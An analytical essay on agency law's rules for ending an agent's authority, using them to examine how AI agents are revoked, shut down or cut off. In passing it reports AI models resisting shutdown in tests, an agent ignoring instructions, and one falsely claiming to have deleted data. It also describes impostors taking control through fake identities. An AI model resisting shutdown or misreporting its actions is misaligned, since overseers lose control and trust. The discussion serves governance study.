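# Termination and Revocation of Agency as a Legal Model for Shutting Down AI Agents

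## How does an agent's authority end in law?

Agency law governs situations in which one person, the agent, acts for another person or organisation, the principal, as when a broker sells a house for its owner. Anyone the agent deals with on the principal's behalf is a third party. Some of the rules cover who may end an agent's authority, when it stops, and who has to know. Legal scholars have used agency law to think about AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions for a user, though the name does not make the software an agent in law. The rules on ending authority bear on how people might switch such software off or withdraw its permissions. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) think computer scientists can learn from agency law, even though it does not fit AI agents directly. Judging how much they can learn from the rules on ending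 authority requires knowing how those rules work between people.

### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose Rosa owns a bicycle shop and hires Ben to order stock. She tells him to spend no more than $2,000 on any one order. She also tells her tyre supplier that Ben does the shop's buying, but does not mention the limit. Rosa is the principal, Ben the agent and the supplier the third party.

Ben has actual authority when he orders $1,500 worth of tyres. An agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wishes it. This covers much that the principal never spells out. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells an assistant only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 postal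 service. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, an assistant goes out with five dollars to fetch the boss a coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the boss's account. That assistant probably has no actual authority to buy the machine.

Now suppose Ben orders $3,000 worth of tyres. He has no actual authority to do so, but the order binds Rosa because he has apparent authority. An actor has this power to bind a principal when a third party reasonably believes, based on the principal's own words or conduct, that the actor has authority. Ben's own assurances to the supplier would not be enough. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley justifies such results on the ground that whoever chooses to do business through an agent should bear the foreseeable consequences. Otherwise, she argues, third parties would deal only with people who could prove they were principals.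 Apparent authority can outlast actual authority, but the rules that follow concern actual authority.

### What a Restatement is

The standard American statement of these rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. A Restatement sets out, in numbered sections with comments, the rules that courts have built up case by case. Courts often follow one, but it is not legislation and does not bind them.

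According to Deborah DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, the three successive Restatements of Agency (1933, 1958 and 2006) have helped make agency law more uniform across the American states, and they carry the scholarly authority in this field that treatises carry in others. DeMott, a law professor at Duke, was the Reporter, or principal drafter, of the 2006 Restatement. Seven states, including California and Montana, have put many of the general rules into statute, and she reports that cases there often come out the same way. Dalley finds the 2006 Restatement's explanations limited and sometimes unpersuasive, but she mostly disputes the reasons given for the rules, and she offers her own theory to explain the same doctrine better.

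### Six ways for authority to end

The Institute's § 3.06 lists six ways actual authority may end. Sections 3.07 to 3.10 specify when the first five take effect.

| Way (§ 3.06) | Event | When actual authority ends | Whose notice matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual agent dies | At death | Nobody's |
| 2 | An individual principal dies | When the agent has notice of the death | The agent's; a third party's notice also counts against that third party |
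| 1 and 2 | An organisation, as agent or principal, ceases to exist, begins a process that will end its existence, or has suspended powers | At that event, unless other law provides differently | § 3.07 contains no notice requirement |
| 3 | An individual principal loses capacity | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it | The agent's; a third party's notice also counts against that third party |
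| 3 | A principal that is an organisation loses capacity | At the loss | § 3.08 contains no notice requirement |
| 4 | The end that principal and agent agreed on arrives | As they agreed | Depends on the agreement |
| 4 | Circumstances change | When the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent | The agent's, as part of the test |
| 5 | The principal revokes | When the agent has notice | The agent's |
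| 5 | The agent renounces | When the principal has notice | The principal's |
| 6 | An event named in a statute occurs | As the statute provides | Depends on the statute |

Under § 1.04(4), a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, or have received an effective notification of it. Ben therefore cannot keep his authority by leaving Rosa's letter unopened.

The rule on a principal's death is less harsh than it used to be. Say Rosa dies on Monday while Ben is away at a trade fair, he orders tyres on Tuesday, and the news reaches him on Thursday. Under § 3.07(2) he still had actual authority on Tuesday, and the order binds Rosa's estate. But if the supplier had already heard of her death, it could not hold the estate to the order, even though Ben didn't know. Under the older rule, which Samuel Williston described in a passage of his contracts treatise (now online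 as Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority*), the principal's death ended the agent's power even if neither the agent nor the third party knew of it. By the time Williston wrote, several courts had retreated from that rule because of the hardship it caused, except for acts that the agent had to do in the principal's name.

*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, not a stand-in. On that view, an agent's authority requires a living principal, which explains the old rule. Under the 2006 text, death still terminates authority, but the termination takes effect only when someone who would be harmed by not knowing has notice of the death.

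Some legislatures address the same problem with a single rule. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023), revocation, the principal's death and the principal's incapacity each end the agency "as to every person having notice of the termination". An agency can therefore end for someone who has notice while continuing for someone who does not. The Restatement instead treats agents and third parties separately. Actual authority generally depends on what the agent has notice of, while the position of third parties depends largely on apparent authority.

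Loss of capacity ends an agent's authority much as death does, but only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled the principal incapable. If Rosa spends a confused week in hospital and recovers, Ben keeps his authority because he never had notice of either. Under § 3.08(2), Rosa may also sign a document that keeps an agent's authority in force after she loses capacity, or that brings it into force only then. The durable power of attorney, which many people sign in old age, is a familiar example.

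Divorce illustrates the sixth way, termination by statute. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's guide *Revoking (Canceling) a Power of Attorney* lists filing a court action to end the marriage as an event that can cancel the power if the agent is the principal's spouse, unless the document's special instructions provide otherwise. This can happen even if the spouse who files has forgotten that the power of attorney exists.

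### When the agent has to work it out

Under § 3.09(2), an agent's authority can end without anyone telling the agent. Suppose Rosa asks Ben to order forty winter bicycles for her shop. Before he places the order, he reads in the local paper that a flood has wrecked the shop and its storeroom. Rosa has not withdrawn the instruction, but Ben should reasonably conclude that she no longer wants the bicycles, and his authority to buy them ends at that point.

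This rule follows from the definition of actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes when he acts, and that may be weeks after the principal spoke. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reprints, requires the agent to read instructions as a sensible person in the same position would, taking account of any surrounding facts that have come to the agent's notice and of the agent's fiduciary duty (a duty to act loyally for someone else's benefit). So Ben cannot defend the purchase by pointing to the literal words of his September instructions. He would also breach § 8.09, which requires an agent to act only within the scope of actual authority.

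The test is objective, so a careless agent who fails to draw the obvious conclusion loses authority just as a careful one does. It also depends on what the agent has reason to know. If Ben is abroad and has no reason to know of the flood, his authority continues. Some cases are harder. If the flood had spoiled only a corner of the storeroom, a reasonable buyer might go either way, and the sensible course would be to ring Rosa and ask. The California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* (2010) contains a cruder version of the idea, under which an agency ends on "the extinction of its subject". An agent who was to sell a painting has no authority left once the painting burns. Section 3.09(2) goes well beyond that, because it can end Ben's authority even though the bicycles are still for sale and he could still buy them, if he should conclude that Rosa would no longer want him to.

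### The power to revoke and the right to revoke

A principal can end an agent's actual authority by revoking it in a communication to the agent, and the agent can end it by renouncing it in a communication to the principal. Section 3.10 applies "Notwithstanding any agreement between principal and agent", so either can end the authority even if they had agreed that it would last longer. If Rosa promises Ben in a signed contract that he will do the shop's buying for a full year, but tells him in April to stop, his authority ends in April.

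Lawyers distinguish the power to revoke, which is the ability to end authority effectively, from the right to revoke, which is the freedom to do so without breaching a contract. Rosa still has the power, but she gave up the right when she made her promise. A principal can have one without the other because agency and contract are different relationships that often overlap. Kleinberger (2011) explains in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* that agency rests on consent and needs no payment or bargain, so a volunteer can be an agent. When principal and agent also sign a contract, either relationship can end while obligations under the other remain.

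Suppose a company appoints a sales agent for twelve months at $5,000 a month and revokes her authority after month four, through no fault of hers. Her authority ends as soon as she has notice, and any sale she then tries to make for the company is outside it. But the company promised her eight more months at $5,000, so she can claim at most $40,000 in lost pay. A court deducts what she earns elsewhere in those months, or could have earned with reasonable effort, because contract law does not compensate her for losses she could reasonably have avoided. If she finds work at $3,000 a month for the last six months, the company owes $40,000 − $18,000 = $22,000. If she turns down an equivalent job at the same pay that was open to her from the first day of month five, the company may owe nothing. If the contract had no fixed term and no promise about duration, the company would normally have had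 the right to revoke as well as the power.

An agent can also end her own authority by renouncing it. If she quits after month four, her authority ends when the company has notice. The company cannot force her to go on selling, but it can claim its loss. If a comparable replacement costs $6,000 a month, $1,000 more than she did, the loss over the remaining eight months is $8,000.

The California Supreme Court's *Stoll v. Stoll* (1936) shows the same split in a family dispute. John Stoll persuaded his son Edwin to leave another job and manage John's business at the same salary until John's estate was finally distributed. John's wife and other sons also signed the agreement. In December 1931 a court declared John incompetent, and an earlier ruling had settled that this ended Edwin's authority, though John had not revoked it. The trial court dismissed Edwin's claim for damages before trial.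 The Supreme Court revived it against John's widow, both personally and as administrator of the estate, reasoning that the agency was terminable but that Edwin was entitled to be "made whole" if he proved his allegations. She was answerable personally because she had agreed to be bound by the contract and then, Edwin alleged, demanded that his services end and helped to prevent him from performing it. The court did not hold that every such contract survives. It quoted Floyd Mechem's view that most contracts for personal services carry an implied condition that either party's death ends them without liability.

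### Why a promise not to revoke does not keep authority alive

Courts often enforce promises by awarding money, so Ben's damages are unremarkable. But we still need to explain why he loses his authority in the meantime, whatever the contract provides.

Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which the agent acts subject to the principal's control. Under comment f(1) to that section, which Desai and Riedl quote, control requires that the principal be able, throughout the relationship, to assess the agent's performance, give instructions, and "terminate the agency relationship by revoking the agent's authority". On this view, an agency that the principal cannot revoke comes close to contradicting the definition. If Ben could keep making contracts in Rosa's name after she told him to stop, he would not be acting under her control, and so would not be her agent.

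DeMott gives a better reason than the definition of agency for why a principal can revoke even after promising not to. One might object to relying on the definition alone, since agency could be defined to let a competent adult give up that power. DeMott starts from the fact that an agent's acts bind the principal directly, so Rosa owes the supplier the money, not Ben. The agent's role depends on the principal's present wishes, because the agent has to interpret instructions as the principal would now want, and the principal can issue new ones at any time. *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014), an earlier chapter by DeMott in a collection on the philosophy of fiduciary law, sets out the argument at length. A promise not to revoke records what the principal wanted on the day she made it. If that promise could override what she wants today, the agent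 would be representing Rosa's earlier wishes against her current ones. DeMott therefore says that a principal has power to terminate the agent's authority, "albeit in breach of contract".

The US Supreme Court relied on the same link between control and agency in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), a case DeMott discusses. The sponsors of a California ballot initiative wanted to defend it in federal court as agents of the state. The Court found that they were not agents, because they answered to no one and decided for themselves what to argue.

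DeMott's account fits revocation well but the durable power of attorney less well. Once Rosa has permanently lost capacity, she may have no present wishes that the law will recognise, and her agent continues to act under a document she can no longer revise. Section 3.08(2) even allows her to confer authority irrevocably regardless of that loss. Perhaps the best reading is that present wishes govern for as long as the principal can form them, and that the durable power deliberately provides for the time when she cannot. Whether or not that reading is right, the durable power does not justify an agent in continuing after a competent principal has said to stop.

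### Powers given as security

One large exception covers powers that look like an agent's authority but serve someone other than the principal. Suppose Rosa borrows $20,000 and, as part of the loan, gives the lender power to sell her delivery van if she fails to repay. This resembles Ben's authority to buy tyres, since the lender can transfer Rosa's property to a third party, but the lender holds the power to protect itself. The Restatement calls this a power given as security. Under § 3.12, the creator gives it to protect a title or to secure the performance of a duty, and the holder uses it for its own benefit or a third person's.

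Rosa cannot ordinarily revoke the lender's power, because otherwise a borrower in default would always revoke it. Under § 3.13, the power also survives her loss of capacity, and it survives her death if the debt does. The power ends when she repays the loan, when a sale becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up. The parties can agree otherwise. A similar rule protects a proxy to vote shares if the shareholder has made it irrevocable as legislation allows.

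This is consistent with the argument from control, because the lender never agreed to act for Rosa or under her direction. The same firm can be both agent and creditor. A stockbroker who lends a client money to buy shares acts as the client's agent when placing orders and as a creditor when collecting the debt. DeMott notes that if the account falls below the agreed level of collateral, the broker may sell the client's shares over the client's objection, and in doing so exercises a creditor's right that an agent's duties do not restrict.

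A real security interest can be hard to tell from an agent's ordinary hope of being paid. In older cases, courts asked whether the agent had a "power coupled with an interest". In *McKellop v. DeWitz* (1914), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required an interest in the property itself, one that the agent could convey in the agent's own name if the principal died. An interest in the proceeds was not enough. Section 3.12 is broader because it covers a power that secures a duty, such as repayment, as well as one that protects a title, but an agent's interest in a commission still does not qualify. The owner of a house can therefore revoke a broker's authority the day before a sale, even if the broker expects five per cent of the price.

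## Does revoking an AI agent's authority shut it down?

After a homeowner revokes her broker's authority, he may still have her house keys, and he can still call a buyer and offer the house. Revocation changes the legal effect of what he does next but doesn't physically stop him. Revoking authority is easier to confuse with stopping the agent when the agent is software, because a single "cancel" button may withdraw a user's permission, block a login and halt a program at the same time.

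### Authority, access and operation

Ending an AI agent's authority, cutting off its access and stopping the program are separate acts. Authority is the user's legal permission for the software to act for her. Access means that other systems accept the software's requests, which often depends on a credential (a digital token or key that proves what the software may do). The program can keep running without either, and only a shutdown stops it.

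Suppose Rosa, the bicycle-shop owner, replaces Ben with an AI agent that orders stock through her tyre supplier's website. On Monday she emails the agent's provider to say that the agent must buy nothing more. The email ends her permission, but until the provider acts on it, the agent keeps running with a working login and could order fifty tyres that night. If she sends no email but the supplier blocks all automated buyers, the agent loses access to that site, though it is still running and Rosa still wants it to buy. If a power cut takes down the provider's servers, the agent stops, but Rosa has withdrawn nothing and the login is still valid, so the buying resumes when the power returns.

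A recent lawsuit shows that an AI agent can retain access to a site after losing permission to use it. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Amazon revoked the AI company Perplexity's permission to use its site and put up technical blocks against Perplexity's shopping assistant. Shoppers still wanted the assistant to shop for them, and their logins stayed valid. A federal court barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, and an appeals court lifted the ban in August.

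An AI agent can also keep running after the task the user had in mind is over. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes an agent that started background processes with no condition for ending them. When asked about such processes in general, the agent correctly identified the risk of wasted computing resources, but it did nothing about the processes it had already started.

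### Can software have authority to lose?

Strictly speaking, Rosa's AI agent may never have had any authority for her to revoke. Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency requires both principal and agent to be persons, which § 1.04 defines as individuals, organisations and other entities that can have rights and obligations. The commentary, as quoted by Wu, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, Powell (2020) reads the Restatement the same way, though he expects increasingly autonomous systems to test it.

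On this view, Rosa's software has the same legal standing as her delivery van. She can stop using the van, sell it or take out the battery, but she cannot revoke its authority, so Section 3.10, the rule on revocation, does not apply directly to software. Desai and Riedl add in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human, so agency law cannot explain the basis of their relationship.

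The 2025 preprint of Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* reports an "apparent consensus" that AI agents are not agents at common law, but suggests treating agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for applying agency law to more autonomous software. Simon Chesterman, whom the preprint quotes, thinks almost the opposite. He argues that agency stops being useful just where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. In any case, a spectrum would be awkward for revocation. If the software orders tyres at noon, a court needs to know whether its authority had ended by then, and finding that it was somewhat like an agent would not settle that.

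One reply is to use the rules only as an analogy. Kolt calls agency law an "analytic lens" and does not ask how it applies to AI agents in court. Desai and Riedl treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to build software that meets it. This reply is compatible with § 1.04 because it does not depend on the software being an agent. But Rosa cannot learn from an analogy whether she has to pay for the tyres.

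Another reply still applies agency law but identifies a different agent. Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that an AI shopping assistant cannot be a legal agent, but that the company operating it for customers might be, with the customer as principal. A court would probably look at how the customer deployed and configured the software and which terms she accepted. Some providers' terms already declare an agency relationship, but other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because an agent's duties are so demanding.

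If the provider is the agent, § 3.10 works much as it does between people. Rosa's notice goes to a company, which can read it, act on it and be held responsible for ignoring it. Under § 8.09, an agent may act only within its actual authority, and it is a close inference that the company would also have to stop its software from buying for her.

The reply does not cover every AI agent, though. An earlier version of the Cheong paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' manuscripts to publishers. LitAI would be the author's legal agent. But a traveller who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent is at best a third party dealing with the airline, and someone who uses a chatbot only to look up fares has no agent. And if a user runs the software on her own computer, it is hard to see the developer as acting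 for her each time the software buys something.

In that earlier version, Cheong and colleagues called the service provider "the only plausible option" for the role of legal agent. They now argue that the companies that train the model, host it and build the product around it all shape what the software does, and that none of them alone fits the role. For a firm like LitAI, which takes on a client and runs the software for her, the earlier answer still seems right. If a user assembles her AI agent from several companies' products, it may be unclear which of them she should notify.

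### Termination as a sanction

The published version of *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats termination as one of three mechanisms for enforcing an agent's obligations, alongside legal penalties and informal sanctions such as damage to reputation. All three punish misconduct and thereby deter it.

Kolt thinks the penalties that deter people from misbehaving transfer badly to AI agents. Software does not by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison give it no reason to behave, and it may be just as insensitive to a bad reputation. Developers could try to build in these motives, but he warns that this might backfire, because an AI agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. That would make shutdown, one of the main ways of preventing harm, less effective.

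He thinks termination itself may be too costly or impractical in high-stakes settings, where stopping the system would cause large economic losses, and may fail if the system can resist. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a deployed model.

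Both obstacles affect whether an AI agent keeps operating much more than whether it keeps its authority. Suppose an agent schedules every delivery for a supermarket chain. The chain can withdraw its permission with one message to the provider, but if it has no other scheduling system, the lorries stop. A program that resists shutdown does not keep its user's permission by doing so, just as a dismissed employee does not keep his job by refusing to leave the office. Kolt's argument is a good reason not to rely on revocation for safety, but it does not show that the legal rule would fail to end the agent's authority.

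Termination also loses much of its deterrent value when the agent is software. Desai and Riedl observe that a human agent who wants to keep the position will probably try to do what the principal wants. Software need not want to keep its position. The prospect of termination may therefore do nothing to prevent a first mistake, although ending the software's work can still prevent later ones.

### Stopping and reversing through interfaces

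Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because they look for control outside the AI agent. Their main tool is the application programming interface, or API, a fixed format in which one program can send requests to another and receive replies. An AI agent can buy a book only if the seller's system accepts its request and the bank's system accepts the seller's, so either system can block the purchase.

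In one example, Marla's AI agent buys a record player for $399. If she has set an alert for payments above $250, her bank emails her and she can ask the card company to stop the transaction. If she notices later, she can contest it through a chargeback, which reverses the payment. In another example, she asks the agent for references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a book priced at $24 million and tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

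Sellers and other services can also limit how often software uses their systems, reject its requests or ban it. Desai and Riedl expect that nobody will deal with a provider whose AI agent causes too many returns and chargebacks. They also want AI agents to explain what they are about to do before any irreversible step, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding while that is still easy.

Revocation applies only to the future, so if Ben has already bought the tyres, Rosa's letter does not reverse the purchase. These controls can, through a chargeback. But banks and sellers check things such as whether the card works and whether the buyer can pay. They do not know that Rosa changed her mind at breakfast unless someone tells them. A $60 order placed at lunch with a valid card would pass every check, so she still has to cancel the login or the card.

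The approach is also weaker outside shopping, because actions such as deleting a file have no equivalent of a chargeback. Desai and Riedl mention a security researcher at Meta whose AI agent, built on the program OpenClaw, ignored her instructions about archiving her email. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can enter any command she could, including those that delete files. In such a case, the most useful control may be the ability to stop the program itself.

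### Giving notice to software

The comparisons below are inferences from the Restatement's rules, except where credited to a particular writer. Between people, an unopened letter can count as notice of revocation. This is fair to the principal because the agent can open the letter and has good reason to.

For software, "notice" could mean that a message has reached the program, that the model has processed it, or that the surrounding system has changed a setting so that it no longer carries out purchases. Only the last reliably stops the purchases. The OpenClaw incident shows that an instruction can reach an AI agent without changing what it does. A sensible design would therefore have ordinary code check the user's permission before each purchase, however the model interprets her message.

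An AI agent may also be unable to tell whether a revocation is genuine. Cheong and colleagues point out that it processes all the text before it in the same way and cannot reliably verify who is giving an instruction. In one case they cite, someone obtained administrator access by using a false display name in a new channel. An impostor could use the same trick to stop Rosa's AI agent or, more worryingly, to tell it that she has changed her mind again and wants it to resume. Desai and Riedl note that in the experiments from which that case comes, malicious users started all the malicious behaviour, often with considerable effort, and sometimes failed. That is somewhat reassuring, but a revoked AI agent may well face a determined impostor, so restarting it should require stronger proof of identity than stopping it.

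The user also cannot rely on an AI agent's own report that it has stopped. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a stored file, but they remained in the text of the current session. Confirmation should come from a record outside the model, such as the provider's log of running processes.

All this favours treating the provider, where there is one, as the recipient of notice. Rosa's permission would then end when the provider had notice, even if its engineers took another hour to halt the program.

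### Working out that the user has changed her mind

Section 3.09(2) requires an agent to do more than read messages. Ben had to infer from a report of a flood that Rosa no longer wanted her winter bicycles. Could a developer build an AI agent to make such inferences?

The closest work in computer science concerns value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want when their instructions are incomplete. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an earlier paper by Riedl and Desai, compares this with implied authority, which also depends on filling gaps in instructions. Under Section 3.09(2), the passage of time matters too, so the software would have to determine whether Rosa wants the bicycles today, not only what she meant in September.

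Cheong and colleagues object that AI agents have no independent reason to be cautious. In their view, the standard for judging a human agent's conduct becomes a design specification that someone must write in advance. That is a serious difficulty for a rule about events that nobody foresaw, but the specification doesn't have to name each event, such as a flood. A developer could instruct the software to look for relevant news before any large purchase and to ask the user if something might have changed her mind. Current models can read a report of a flood and identify why it matters to a shop.

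Deciding when the agent should ask is harder. Suppose that buying unwanted bicycles would cost Rosa $4,000 in return fees, and answering a question costs her $10 worth of time. If *p* is the chance that she has changed her mind, going ahead without asking costs her $4,000 × *p* on average. Asking is cheaper whenever *p* is above 10 ÷ 4,000, or 0.25 per cent. For an inner tube that she can return for $5, a $10 question is never worth it. Desai and Riedl warn that an AI agent that confirms every action will frustrate its users, and they call for more research on when it should seek clarification or confirmation.

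This design would be more cautious than the law. Ben's legal authority would continue, because a 0.25 per cent chance that Rosa has changed her mind would not lead a reasonable agent to conclude that she has. Software can pause earlier because asking her takes so little effort. But it should not expand its own permission based on outside information, since anyone can publish a false story. If a fake report of a flood delays an order, Rosa loses a little time, but a fake message that appears to raise her spending limit could cost her a lot of money.

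### When the user dies

If Rosa died, Ben would keep his authority only until he had notice, and he would probably hear within days from her family or the staff. An AI agent with a valid card might go on ordering tyres for months, because nobody thinks to tell it.

Software cannot have notice in the legal sense, so applying the rule literally would leave the permission in force forever. The rule works better if the provider is the agent, because the permission then ends when Rosa's executor writes to the company. But the executor may not know that the subscription exists. A developer could guard against this by making the permission expire every month or so unless the user renews it. Agency law already allows this, because principal and agent can agree in advance when authority will end.

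If the provider is a company and ceases to exist, its authority as Rosa's agent ordinarily ends at once, without notice to anyone. The program may still keep running on a rented server until the bill falls due, so it could go on buying for Rosa after that authority has ended.

### Refusing and resigning

When an AI model refuses a request, such as writing fake reviews for Rosa's shop, it declines one task and may order tyres a minute later. The refusal is a little like renunciation, but renunciation ends the agent's authority. A human agent who refused to write the reviews would not have resigned either.

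Refusal is closer to the limit on an agent's duty to obey. Drawing partly on § 8.09, Cheong and colleagues say that an agent must follow lawful instructions, refuse unlawful ones, and tell the principal when it declines. Telling the principal matters for software too, because if an AI agent stops ordering without telling Rosa, she may find out only when the tyres run out.

A provider closing a customer's account is the better parallel to renunciation. The provider has decided to stop acting for her, and if it is her legal agent, its authority ends when she has notice. If it had promised a year's service, it might also owe her damages, as a human agent might for leaving early.

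### The duty to obey and Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models that comes close to imposing a duty of obedience. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to keep humans in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027. The code covers the company's in-house AI, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules.

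The comparison with § 8.09 is also an inference. Both § 8.09 and the draft give a present instruction priority over an unfinished job. If Rosa tells Ben to stop halfway through an order, the fact that she wanted it yesterday does not entitle him to finish it. Similarly, a model that followed the draft would not resist shutdown to complete the purchase.

But § 8.09 concerns what an agent may do for a principal, so Ben can obey Rosa's order to stop buying and go to work for someone else. A model that accepts shutdown stops running. A person can also resign, but a rule that makes a model accept shutdown gives it no matching right to leave. Ben also owes his duty to Rosa, who can sue him if he breaks it. Microsoft's draft is a specification for its own products, and ignoring it would not by itself make a model owe a user anything.

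Section 8.09 is effective partly because Ben can be held liable and has money and a reputation to lose. A model has neither, so Microsoft would have to make it obey through training and through controls around the model. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any models when it published it.

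## Who is bound if an AI agent keeps acting after revocation?

Revocation ends an agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it, but the people the agent deals with may not know. If Rosa dismisses Ben on Monday and he orders tyres on Tuesday from the shop's usual supplier, someone has to bear the cost of tyres Rosa didn't want. An AI agent that keeps buying after its user withdraws permission creates the same problem.

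### Apparent authority after revocation

Under § 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the end of actual authority "does not by itself end any apparent authority". This lingering apparent authority, as lawyers call it, lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Rosa has to pay for Tuesday's tyres because she once told the supplier that Ben did the shop's buying and has said nothing since. If she had phoned the supplier on Monday evening to say that this had changed, the order would not bind her. The news need not come from Rosa. A supplier who had read in the local paper that Ben was on trial for stealing from the shop could hardly assume he was still its buyer.

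A new supplier who has only Ben's word that he acts for Rosa cannot use § 3.11 against her. But she may be liable under § 2.05 if she learns that Ben is approaching new suppliers in her name and takes no reasonable steps to warn them, and one of them justifiably ships goods as a result.

Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, gives an example of an agent who knows his authority has ended. A collector writes to an auctioneer that a friend will bid for a table on his behalf, up to £75. The collector then finds a similar table for £50 and cancels the friend's instructions by letter, but doesn't tell the auctioneer. The friend goes to the auction anyway and buys the table in the collector's name for £40, thinking he will be pleased. The collector has to pay. Higgins prefers to say that the friend has lost his authority but kept his power to bind the collector, since "apparent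 authority" can suggest that the friend still had permission.

The classic English case is *Drew v. Nunn* (1879). Nunn had led Drew, a trader, to understand that Nunn's wife could order goods on credit and that Nunn would pay. Nunn later became insane and entered a mental home. While he was there, his wife ordered boots and shoes from Drew, who had no notice of the insanity, and she did not pay. When Nunn recovered, Drew sued him for the price and won. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

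The three appeal judges gave different reasons. Brett thought Nunn's insanity had ended his wife's authority, but that the loss should fall on the innocent party whose representation had caused it. Bramwell thought only dementia would have ended her authority, and there was no evidence of that. Cotton found it unnecessary to decide whether her authority had ended, because Nunn was liable in any case for whatever she ordered before Drew had notice. Higgins finds it hard to extract a firm rule from the judgments. Cotton's reasoning is the closest to § 3.11, since it makes liability depend on Drew's notice, whether or not the wife still had authority.

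American courts reached similar results when insurers dismissed agents without telling their customers. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Insurance Company v. McCain* (1878), an agent, B. F. Smith, had collected the first premium on a $5,000 life policy. His sub-agent received the second premium five days before it was due and passed it to Smith in time. The insurer had ended Smith's powers without telling the policyholder, and it later denied his authority. The Court held that people who deal with an agent may rely on his authority continuing until they learn otherwise. It also treated the insurer's silence after Smith reported the payment as adopting what he had done. The customer's case was stronger than Drew's because the insurer knew of the payment and could have objected.

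In the New York case *McNeilly v. Continental Life Ins. Co.* (1876), the insurer said it had told its customer to stop paying through the former agent. The court ruled that the insurer remained bound unless notice of the revocation had reached the customer. A company that withdraws an AI agent's permission would therefore be wise to keep proof that its suppliers received notice.

If the principal does not have to pay, the third party may have a claim against the agent. Higgins explains that under *Collen v. Wright* (1857), someone who makes a contract as another's agent implicitly promises that he has authority. An honest mistake is no defence. In *Yonge v. Toynbee* (1910), solicitors defended a defamation claim for a client who, unknown to them, had become insane, and the Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's wasted costs. An AI provider that is its customer's legal agent might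 face a similar claim if its software kept buying after the customer revoked its authority. But a supplier that knew of the revocation would struggle to bring this claim, because it would not have relied on the implied promise.

### Three orders after a revocation

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy packaging. The software is not strictly a legal agent, but we treat it as one here. The agent's credential expires at 10:00. At 9:00 the company sends a revocation, which the agent receives at 9:02. The company also tells Apex, a regular supplier, but forgets to tell Birch, another regular supplier. Apex reads the message at 9:00. The agent places an order with each supplier at 9:01, 9:30 and 10:15.

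At 9:01 the agent has no notice of the revocation, so it still has actual authority and its order from Birch binds the company. Its order from Apex probably does too, even though Apex knows the company has changed its mind. Unlike the rule on a principal's death, § 3.10 does not count a third party's own notice against that party. A court might still be reluctant to let Apex profit from an order it knew the company didn't want. The company would be safer if it also told Apex that it would not accept any order the agent placed after 9:00.

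By 9:30 the agent has no actual authority. The order from Apex does not bind the company, but the one from Birch does, because Birch has dealt with this agent for months and has no reason to think anything has changed.

The result at 10:15 depends on whether Birch checks credentials. If its system checks them, it will reject the order because the credential has expired. If its staff accept orders by email without checking credentials, the expiry has no effect on what they believe, and the order probably still binds the company. That could change if the company had asked its suppliers to check the credential on every order, because Birch would then find it hard to argue that not checking was reasonable.

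Now suppose that the company issues a fresh credential every five minutes for as long as it wants the agent to buy. The last one, issued at 8:59, expires at 9:04. If Birch checks credentials, it now rejects the 9:30 order as well. Otherwise, the shorter life makes no difference.

| Order placed | Apex, told at 9:00 | Birch, not told, does not check credentials | Birch, not told, checks a credential that expires at 10:00 | Birch, not told, checks a five-minute credential |
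|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:01 | Probably binds the company | Binds the company | Binds the company | Binds the company |
| 9:30 | Does not bind it | Binds the company | Binds the company | Birch rejects the order |
| 10:15 | Does not bind it | Probably binds the company | Birch rejects the order | Birch rejects the order |

A drawback of short-lived credentials is that the company has to issue twelve an hour. If the system that issues them breaks down, then within five minutes the agent can no longer buy from suppliers like Birch, even though nobody has revoked anything.

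A long-lived credential can also increase the company's exposure. Because the company issued it, a supplier that has never dealt with the company might treat it as the company's own statement that the agent may buy. If so, a credential that stays valid for an hour after revocation could create apparent authority with new suppliers, who would otherwise have only the agent's word.

### When the agent has appointed others

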